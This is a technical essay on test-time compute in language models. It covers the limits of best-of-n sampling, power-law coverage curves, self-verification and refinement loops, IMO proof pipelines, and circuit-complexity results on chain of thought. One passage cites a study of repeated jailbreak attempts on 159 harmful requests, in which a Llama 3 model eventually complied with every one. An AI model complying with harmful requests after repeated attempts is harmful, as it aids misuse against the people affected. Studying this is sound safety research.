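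If the tail were exponential, about one paper in 1,100 would be 6 standard deviations above average, and the price would fall from \$10 billion to \$11,000. So whether it is feasible to close the gap depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which nobody in the LessWrong thread had measured.

A small sample doesn't settle this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) predicts the expected best score of $N$ draws as the mean plus the standard deviation times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables. It assumes only that the upper tail is normal, and for a total budget of 1,000 draws, its schedule allots just 65 to estimation. The prediction may be accurate enough to allocate a budget of that size. But 65 draws contain almost no information about one-in-a-million events, so for a large gap the prediction would depend almost entirely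 on the assumption of a normal tail.

All of this also assumes a perfect scorer. With an imperfect one, extra draws can make the result worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if the scorer's errors have heavy tails, then beyond some number of draws the selected answer is increasingly likely to be one whose score is far too high.

### What happened when researchers drew thousands of answers

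Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*, named after the theorem that a monkey typing at random for long enough will produce any given text. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs in the language Lean, and programming contests. They also made up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and requests from software projects. The models are long outdated, but how their scores grew with more samples is still informative.

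Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% scored by the best single-attempt system at the time. On the programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

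Several attempts by a weaker model sometimes solved more problems than one attempt by a stronger model, and at a lower cost. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for \$10.80 in total, whereas one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for \$51. With a fixed amount of computation, the 8B version of Llama 3 always had higher coverage than the 70B version on competition mathematics, but the 70B version almost always did better on programming contests. Repeated sampling can therefore make up for some difference in model quality, but how much depends on the task.

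Tests could identify correct answers to the programming tasks, and proof checkers could identify correct Lean proofs, although 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution. No such checker was available for competition mathematics. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 10,000 answers per problem instead of 100, its coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the answers selected by voting or a trained scorer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

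The SWE-bench Lite result also comes from a model using a scaffold, Moatless Tools, which lets it move around a codebase and edit files. Each of the 250 attempts was a full, independent run of the model and scaffold together, so the $np$ bound applies with $p$ as the success rate of one whole run. Repeated sampling cannot show how much of that 15.9% was due to the scaffold.

### Why the curves look logarithmic

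Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several orders of magnitude. They modelled coverage $c$ after $k$ attempts as

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each model and task. Coverage rises towards 1 when both are negative. The fit was good for most tasks but poor for some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs. Models of the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so that going from one level of coverage to another took roughly the same multiple of attempts for a small model as for a large one.

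This seems puzzling because the failure rate on a single problem, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If Gemma-2B had the same 0.02% success rate on every contest problem, 10,000 attempts at each problem would have solved 86% of them. It solved 7.1%, so nearly all of its successes must have come from a few problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that this spread of difficulty explains the shape of the curves. After $k$ attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about $1/k$. Suppose the density of problems with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, with $b$ now positive. Then the share of problems below $1/k$ is proportional to

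$$\int_0^{1/k} p^{\,b-1}\,dp = \frac{k^{-b}}{b}.$$

The unsolved share therefore falls as a power of $k$, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts would halve the number of unsolved problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share follows such a power law only if the success rates have this kind of tail near zero.

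They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and on data from many varied attempts to jailbreak models, or get them to comply with requests they were trained to refuse, using 159 harmful requests. In both datasets, as attempts increased, the failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems or requests and as a power law on average. The exception was an 8B Llama 3 model, which complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard cases and its average did not follow a power law.

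The near-logarithmic growth of coverage is therefore a different phenomenon from the one dxu described, which concerned the average quality of the answer chosen for one question. The shape of a coverage curve depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage would rise sharply once $k$ reached about $1/p$.

The explanation also limits how far one can extend a curve. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a success rate of one in a million usually can't be distinguished from one in a trillion, because both usually produce no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues handle such problems by fitting a smooth distribution of success rates that matches the number of problems without a success. In their tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, this method recovered the exponent more efficiently than fitting a line to the coverage curve. But a real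 benchmark could contain a cluster of problems that are practically impossible for the model, and then coverage would stall for any feasible number of attempts. The Pythia results on programming contests may be an example.

### When the prompt changes between calls

In all the mathematics and nearly all the evidence so far, every draw starts from the same prompt. Brown and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiments and suggest showing the model test results and its previous attempts. Many scaffolds, including those for iterative refinement, already put earlier attempts into the prompt, so the model's probabilities in a later call differ from those in the first.

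What remains of the $np$ bound is weaker. Let $h_t$ be the prompt of call $t$, which may contain earlier replies. If the scaffold returns one of the model's replies unchanged, then

$$P(\text{scaffold returns } y) \;\le\; E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} P(y \mid h_t)\right].$$

If every $h_t$ is the original prompt $x$, the right-hand side is $np$ again. Otherwise each term can be much larger than $p$, or much smaller if an early reply misleads the model. Even this bound fails if the program assembles its result from several replies, because no single call has to produce all of $y$. In the 20-step task, for instance, about 40 calls are enough on average when each step is checked. If each of those calls had to produce a complete answer, the chance that at least one would succeed is at most 0.004%.

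Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, use a simple mathematical model to study what changing the prompt can achieve. They define a general procedure that makes $n$ calls to a language model, may put earlier answers into each prompt, and returns the answer with the highest score. Best-of-n is the special case where every call uses the original prompt. They assume that the language model learned from a mixture of sources, such as careful and careless writers, and that it infers from the answers already in its prompt which source to imitate.

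Suppose 1% of the writers a model imitates are careful and get a certain problem right 10% of the time, while the others never do. With the original prompt, the model is right once in 1,000 draws. Suppose also that a scorer can recognise careful answers even when they are wrong, and the scaffold puts the first one it finds into the prompt. The model then imitates a careful writer and is right once in ten draws. Finding a careful answer takes about 100 draws on average, so the scaffold needs about 110 draws instead of 1,000. The weights and the scorer are the same in both cases.

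Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Methods that always use the original prompt need roughly $1/p$ calls in the worst case, where $p$ is the probability of the best answer under the whole mixture. For methods that can change the prompt, the corresponding lower limit on the number of calls uses the probability under the most favourable source, and is strictly smaller unless all sources are alike. Their method puts only high-scoring answers back into the prompt. In their experiments, it consistently did better than standard methods with the same verifier and token budget.

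The proof also partly supports dxu's position. In the proof's model, no prompt made of earlier answers can raise the probability of the right answer above what the best single source would give it. If even the careful writers almost never solve the problem, rearranging the prompt will not help much. But this limit follows from the assumption that earlier answers only tell the model whom to imitate. A real language model can also build on an earlier answer, for example by keeping a correct lemma and replacing the step that failed, and the theorem does not cover that.

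Changing the prompt does not guarantee better than logarithmic returns either. If a scaffold searches a tree of plans with five options at each step and cannot distinguish good branches from bad ones, 1,000 calls get it only about four steps deep, and each further step takes five times as many calls as the last. If it can reliably discard the four bad options at each step, the same 1,000 calls get it 200 steps deep. When a scaffold revises a draft repeatedly, total improvement grows logarithmically if the $t$-th revision adds an amount proportional to $1/t$, and linearly if every revision helps equally.

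Someone who shares dxu's view could still reply that a reasoning model's long chain of thought already includes most of what a scaffold can get by changing the prompt, so further calls would add little. That may be true of some models and tasks, but it is an empirical claim that the mathematics of best-of-n does not support. The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which treats each later call as another draw from the same distribution even though its prompt is different.

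## Whether self-checking and refinement do more than best-of-n

A scaffold without tools can have the model judge a finished answer or rewrite it. Judging alone can't exceed the best-of-n limit, which is that $n$ draws make a correct answer at most $n$ times as likely as one draw does. Rewriting sometimes can, because the prompt then also contains the draft and perhaps a criticism of it.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

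Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. On problems like this, a model may be able to reject its own wrong answers. Checking is no easier than answering when the task is to recall a fact, because a model that hasn't learned when a treaty was signed can't check a proposed year either.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the same asymmetry exists for a model's own probabilities. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every model and prompt.

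Huang and colleagues also discuss an objection from information theory. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that a model can't gain information by processing its own output. They reply that the gain is computational, because an answer can follow from what a model knows and still be hard to work out. For example, the rules of multiplication fit on a page and determine the product of any two 20-digit numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that self-checking is useless.

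Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model gains from judging answers. If model $f$ writes the answers and model $g$ judges them, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here $J$ is the average accuracy, $\hat u_g$ is the judge's score, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. In the paper's example, a model answers a question five times and gets it right three times, so its accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts two of the correct answers and one incorrect one. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

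Song and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, sampling 128 answers per question and judging each answer once. On school mathematics problems, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B gained nothing from nearly every method of self-checking. Qwen-2 72B gained 2.3 points when it judged its own answers by reasoning about them and giving a score. When it judged the 0.5B model's answers, it improved them by 21.6 points, whereas the 0.5B model made the 72B model's answers 3.1 points worse. A judge helps most when it is much better than the model that wrote the answers, but in self-checking the same model does both.

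With some methods of judging answers, models achieved a steadily larger share of the possible gain as pretraining computation increased, so newer models may benefit more. Most models gained nothing on tasks that mainly needed factual recall. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers the models had accepted, the gain fell to about zero within a few rounds.

### Sharpening a model with its own probabilities

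A scaffold can also use the model's probabilities as the score, instead of asking the model to judge its answers. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for any procedure that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of. In the simplest version, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer.

Across seven models and six tasks, sharpening with best-of-50 raised accuracy in 24 of the 42 combinations and lowered it in 18, compared with always taking the most probable next token. Relative to this baseline, accuracy rose by 26% for Mistral-7B on competition mathematics and fell by 12% for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Sharpening helps only if a model's correct answers tend to be more probable than its incorrect ones.

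Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a softer form of sharpening called power sampling. Instead of always choosing the most probable answer, they draw from the distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the base distribution. With $\alpha = 4$, which worked best on reasoning tasks, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

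Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model can start an answer in two ways. The first start has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 0.6 but splits evenly into three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights the two starts by $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$, so it chooses the first 31% of the time. Power sampling weights them by $0.4^2$ and $3 \times 0.2^2$, so it chooses the first 57% of the time, because that start leads to the most probable complete answer.

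The sum in the formula runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only ratios of probabilities. The program picks a random point in the current text and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the model writes the new part at its normal temperature, the program accepts the new text $y'$ in place of $y$ with probability

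$$\min\left\{1, \left(\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the method always accepts a text more probable than the current one, and accepts a text half as probable one time in eight. Karan and Du sampled the new parts at a lower temperature, which requires a correction to this formula. They built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewriting steps per block. They estimate that this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

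The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last row is for the same model after reinforcement learning on math problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
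| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, without training or a verifier. But lowering the temperature alone gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained over ordinary sampling on MATH500. With many attempts per problem, the two methods solved about the same share of MATH500. Power sampling made correct answers more frequent without expanding the set of problems the model could eventually solve, as one would expect from dxu's argument.

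Researchers have since mainly tried to make the method use less computation. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) focuses the rewriting on points where the model is uncertain about the next token. This doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong, because sharpening then makes the wrong answer more likely.

### How a 10% error rate limits best-of-n

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a hard problem are correct. The model's verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the incorrect ones. The scaffold draws $n$ answers and returns one of the accepted ones at random.

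Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts on average 10 correct ones and 99 incorrect ones, so an accepted answer is correct only 9.2% of the time. Drawing more answers does not change this percentage. With a perfect verifier, 100 draws would be enough to find a correct answer 63% of the time.

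In general, if a single answer is correct with probability $p$ and the verifier accepts a share $f$ of the incorrect answers, an accepted answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

The chance that an accepted answer is correct is at most $p/f$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly and $f$ is the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer. A verifier with $f = 0.1$ can therefore make success at most ten times as likely. That is enough if the model is already right 41% of the time, as in the primes example, because the verifier would raise its accuracy to 87%. If the model is right once in a million answers, the verifier raises its chance only to about one in 100,000.

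The scaffold can check each answer several times, but this helps only if the verifier makes different mistakes each time. If its errors were independent, a 10% error rate would let only one incorrect answer in 100,000 pass five checks, and answers that passed all five would be correct 99.9% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from incorrect answers that fool the verifier every time, the chance that an answer is correct never exceeds about 17%, however many checks it passes.

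Real verifiers can be worse than the one in this example. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, as a judge of mathematical proofs. Depending on how the prompt was worded, between 18% and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. These percentages also depend on how many of the proofs it was given were correct.

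### Checking 200 answers

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested self-checking by drawing 200 answers per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and having the same model check each answer up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and a proof, looked for errors and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The scaffold chose the answer judged correct in the largest share of its checks. If the top candidates had similar scores but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs.

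The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. LiveBench is a collection of mathematics and reasoning questions, and o1-preview was an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Best of 200 by self-checking | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
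| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Each score comes from a single run, so a difference of one AIME problem means little. The advantage over majority voting on the two LiveBench sets is larger and more convincing. On MATH, self-checking beat majority voting only when it included the pairwise comparisons. Without them, it got 457 questions right.

On one AIME problem, 124 of the model's 200 answers were "1" and only one was the correct answer, 601. Majority voting would have chosen "1". When the model checked its own answers, 601 scored 98% and no answer of "1" scored above 36%. The model could recognise the correct solution far more reliably than it could produce it.

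Among questions with at least one correct candidate answer, the scaffold also chose correctly more often as the number of candidates grew. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger sample is more likely to include a correct answer with a clear and complete argument, which is easier to verify. The earlier example leaves this out because its fixed 10% error rate treats all correct answers as equally easy to recognise.

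Even so, this method is a form of best-of-n. The model wrote every candidate from the original question, so the scaffold's accuracy could not exceed the model's pass@200. The checks brought it closer to that limit but required up to 10,000 extra calls per question.

### When a rewrite is more than a new draw

In a refinement loop, the model sees its draft before it writes again. Let $c$ be the chance that a rewrite turns an incorrect answer into a correct one, and $d$ the chance that it spoils a correct answer. If the answer is correct with probability $p_t$ after $t$ rewrites, then

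$$p_{t+1} = (1-d)\,p_t + c\,(1-p_t).$$

If $c$ and $d$ stay the same from round to round, this probability approaches $c/(c+d)$. If the revision doesn't depend on the draft, each round is a new draw, so $c = p$, $d = 1-p$, and the limit is the original $p$. A model that starts at $p = 1\%$ but has $c = 10\%$ and $d = 2\%$ would approach 83%. If $d$ were 50%, the limit would be 17%.

With a perfect verifier, the loop could stop at the first correct answer, and $d$ would no longer matter. Rewriting would then need about seven rounds for an even chance of success, compared with 69 independent draws. Even if each round took two calls, one for criticism and one for the rewrite, the total would be only about 14 calls. In practice, $c$ would probably fall over time, because the mistakes left after several rounds are the hardest for the model to detect or fix.

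The early evidence on refinement was mixed. Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, popularised the loop in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. Later that year, Stechly and colleagues argued that sampling and selection could explain the apparent gains. In 2024, Huang and colleagues (a different Huang) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without reliable external feedback.

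In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do better. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten items on average. A model wrote an answer and could then revise it, for up to five turns in total. GPT-4.1 judged each version against the checklist.

Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and had gained 1.8 points by the fifth turn, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. But when the experimenters told Claude Opus 4.1 which checklist items it had missed, it gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

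These models could usually fix a fault once someone pointed it out, but rarely found faults themselves. Hints greatly raised $c$ in the formula. The comparison exaggerates the difference between fixing and finding faults, because the hints came from the same checklist that determined the score. Without hints, a model could also fail because it didn't know what the graders wanted, even if its reasoning was sound. On AIME 2024 contest problems, where the goal is clearer, Claude Sonnet 4 did improve its own answers.

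A second pass can also improve an answer for reasons that have little to do with the draft. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, had one model write a draft and another review and improve it. They also had the second model answer without a draft, and review an empty draft that had the right format but no content. The difference in results between the real and empty drafts shows what the draft's content added, and the difference between the empty draft and no draft shows the effect of the reviewing format.

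Gemini Flash scored 89.9% on GPQA on its own and 87.4% when it revised drafts from GPT-4o-mini, which had scored 33.3%. The large improvement over the drafts is therefore not evidence of a gain from revision. In another pair of models, the revising model scored 76.3% alone and 79.3% with drafts, and the content of the drafts made no statistically significant difference.

In programming, however, the second model scored 25.9 points higher in one pair and 42.9 in the other when it reviewed an empty program than when it started from scratch. It did significantly worse with drafts from the weaker model than with empty ones, apparently because the drafts' mistakes misled it. Ning and colleagues think the empty program encouraged the reviewer to produce a complete submission that handled input and output properly. So a change of prompt can raise scores a lot without adding any information about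 the problem, though much of this gain could come from better formatting.

Ning and colleagues always paired two different models in their experiments. If a model reviews its own draft, answering again from scratch would be as accurate on average as the draft, so any gain must come from the reviewing format or the content of the draft. When Ning and colleagues reversed the roles, good drafts usually helped weaker reviewers, so models can build on a draft if it is good enough.

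### The Mathematical Olympiad test

The most direct comparison between a refinement loop and best-of-n uses the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) ran the same loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code execution or any other tools.

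The model first writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. In a new call, instructed to act as a strict grader, it checks the proof step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional further call removes complaints that seem mistaken. The model then revises the proof to address the list, and the checking starts again. The program accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing. Huang and Yang ran this procedure several times per problem.

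Huang and Yang report correct proofs for five of the six problems with each of the three models. They compare this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the most promising one for human graders. GPT-5 scored highest with 38.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 31.6% and Grok-4 with 21.4%. Huang and Yang give their own result as 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%.

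The two methods do not appear to have used the same amount of computation. Huang and Yang don't report the total number of calls or tokens, or how many runs each success took. A run with eight rounds of checking, reviewing and correcting would take about 31 calls, including the first two and the five final checks. Best-of-32 uses roughly as many calls to write its solutions, but ten runs of the other method would take ten times as many.

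The loop also gave the model more tokens for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used all 32,768 of its reasoning tokens on the first draft, and Huang and Yang say that limit is too low for a typical IMO problem. They describe the second step as effectively adding another token budget. Some of the gain could come from longer reasoning rather than from criticism, and Yang's experiments with higher token limits showed how large that effect can be.

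The best-of-32 scores may also be lower than pass@32 would be, because the model chose which solution the graders saw and could have rejected a correct proof. The baseline shows what the model could do with 32 draws and its own selection method, which may have been worse than Huang and Yang's strict checks.

Hints are less of a problem, because the final results for all three models don't rely on them. In the first runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed both hints and still got proofs, though this took more compute.

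The grading is harder to compare. In MathArena's usual procedure (*MathArena*, 2025), two expert judges independently mark each anonymised proof and award points for partial progress. Huang and Yang print their proofs in full as evidence but name no outside graders. They also didn't measure how often their verifier was wrong, though their impression was that it seldom missed critical errors. *RefGrader* likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flags incorrect solutions, though it is poor at giving partial credit.

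MathArena independently ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a second contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's own experts graded the solutions to the ten problems. The loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, and the model alone scored 57.7%. This is strong evidence that the loop improved the proofs. But the baseline was the model alone, so the result doesn't show that the loop beats best-of-n with the same amount of computation.

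Huang and Yang describe the loop as a way to turn latent abilities into rigorous proofs. Their one failure, Problem 6, fits that description. None of the three models solved it with the loop. Gemini's proof wrongly assumed that each tile must lie entirely on one side of the uncovered squares, and the loop never produced a correct argument.

The design of a loop can matter as much as the amount of computation. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a loop that scored more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's on competition mathematics, as graded by experts, with the same base model and about a tenth of the budget. If extra computation were the only reason loops help, a loop with a much smaller budget should have done worse. This comparison is between two loops, so it does not show how many independent draws would have matched the better one.

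## What chain of thought adds to a single pass

Chain of thought is like a small refinement loop, since the model reads everything it has written so far before producing each new token. Cirstea's first objection to dxu was that this intermediate text provably makes transformers more powerful.

### Why a single pass has a fixed depth

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers at every position in the text, using what the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. It updates all positions at the same time. A network with 60 layers therefore processes a prompt of any length in 60 rounds, though each round takes more work when the prompt is longer.

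Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a circuit class contains families with one circuit for each input length $n$. In the three classes below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

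| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND and OR gates that read any number of inputs | Looking up whether a map has a road between two given towns |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which can count | Deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones; multiplying two long numbers |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs; depth grows with $\log n$ | Combining a long list of shuffles of five objects |
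| L | Programs with working memory for only a few counters | Deciding whether two towns are connected by two-way roads |
| NL | The same memory, but the program may guess and needs only one lucky run | The same question with one-way roads |
| P | Programs with polynomial running time | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Most experts believe that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it, so many results about transformers depend on an unproven conjecture.

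### What the theorems say

How much a single pass can compute depends on the precision of the network's internal numbers. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 if its precision grows with $\log n$, which is just enough to store a position in the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for numbers with a constant number of bits, like the 16- or 32-bit numbers in real models. Such a transformer stays within AC0, so on long enough inputs it can't tell whether a string has an odd number of ones. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain inside TC0.

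A very short chain hardly changes this. If the chain has $\log_2 n$ tokens and each token is 0 or 1, there are only $n$ possible chains. A circuit with a little extra depth can check them all in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument for both levels of precision, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a short proof for any fixed vocabulary. But a chain of $n$ such tokens has $2^n$ possibilities, far too many to check in parallel.

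Longer chains add much more. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal compare the problems that transformers can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens, $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$, with those that an ordinary step-by-step machine can solve in a given time:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big).$$

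The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. With a number of tokens proportional to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and remembers only its current state, one of a fixed number. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The left-hand inclusion needs an idealised network, in which attention averages equally over the highest-scoring positions, no position attends to itself, and the normalisation step is slightly more general than usual. The right-hand inclusion holds with or without these assumptions.

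Li and colleagues reach a similar result with constant precision. They prove that a chain of $T$ tokens is enough to compute anything a circuit with $T$ gates can. Their result is "non-uniform", meaning that the transformer can be different for each input length. This gives a class larger than P, called P/poly. A real model has the same weights for short and long prompts, so Merrill and Sabharwal's uniform version is closer to practice in this respect. Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a chain lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one.

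### Writing down one gate at a time

The idea of Li and colleagues' proof is easiest to see on a tiny circuit. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two gates:

$$x_3 = \text{NOT } x_1, \qquad x_4 = x_2 \text{ AND } x_3.$$

The model stores the circuit's wiring in its position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. The encoding at position 2 specifies that the next gate is a NOT gate reading input 1. Attention fetches the value 0, the rest of the layer computes NOT 0, and the model writes 1 as the third token. The encoding at position 3 specifies an AND gate reading positions 2 and 3. Attention fetches a 1 from each, and the model writes 1, which is the answer.

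The model computes one gate per pass and writes down its value, which the next pass can read in its first layer. A few layers are therefore enough, however deep the circuit is. A million gates in series need a million tokens but no extra layers.

This also explains why it doesn't help to have a model write a row of dots before it answers. The dots are the same for every input, so they can't carry a result from one pass to the next.

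### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and a model has to apply four shuffles: swap the first two, move the first object to the end, swap the second and fifth, and reverse the row. If it writes down the order after each shuffle, it writes BACDE, ACDEB, ABDEC, CEDBA. Each order depends only on the previous order and the current shuffle, so each step is no harder in a list of a thousand shuffles than in a list of four.

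Without a chain of thought, the network can't go through the list one shuffle at a time, but it can combine neighbouring shuffles. In one round it merges the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and in the next round it merges the two results. Merging $n$ shuffles takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is 7 rounds for 128 shuffles and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

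Some similar tasks have a shortcut. To add a long list of numbers modulo 7, a network can ignore the order and count how often each number occurs. Combining a list of shuffles of four objects also has a shortcut that fits in TC0, though it is more complicated. Nobody knows one for five objects. Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a list of shuffles of five objects, so a fixed-depth shortcut would make TC0 and NC1 the same class, which would be surprising.

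Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, and with a chain of thought the models solved it well. Training on chains also gives a model more information about the task, so they ran a control in which the model received every intermediate result as a training target but couldn't write any of them down when tested. Its accuracy was mostly about 20%, which is what guessing among five options gives, so the extra information alone didn't solve the task.

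*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the 60 shuffles of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps. Small networks trained with a chain were always right on lists of up to 128 shuffles. Replacing the chain with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Among networks trained without a chain, those with two layers kept track of only about the first 8 shuffles, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

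He and colleagues also prove a limit on some scaffolds. Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times, without a growing chain, is itself a circuit of constant depth. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such procedure can do better than guessing on long random lists of these shuffles. For example, a scaffold that draws ten answers, each in one pass, and has the model check each in one further pass would still fail, because the checks also have constant depth.

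### One long chain or many short ones

A scaffold can use the same number of tokens on one long chain or on many short ones with a vote or a scorer at the end. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a maze-like problem. The model gets a list of connections in random order, a starting point and two destinations, and has to work out which destination is reachable from the starting point.

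They prove that, if L is not contained in TC0, a transformer with one chain of polynomial length can always solve the problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is hardly better than a coin toss on large mazes. The proof extends the circuit argument for a single pass. Voting over many shallow computations adds only one more layer of counting, so the whole procedure stays in TC0, whereas a long chain makes the computation deeper.

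That theorem covers only chains of constant length. To compare longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step of reasoning reveals the neighbours of one point in the maze. They study mazes with $d$ junctions in a row, where each junction offers a path of length $l$ and another of length $2l$ to the next one. A run that can't see ahead needs about $1.5l$ steps per junction on average. If its budget per junction is clearly below that, it succeeds only by happening to take the shorter path at unusually many junctions, and the chance of this falls exponentially with $d$. A majority vote then needs exponentially many runs, while a single run with a total budget slightly above $2ld$ almost always succeeds. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that real transformers obey the simplified model.

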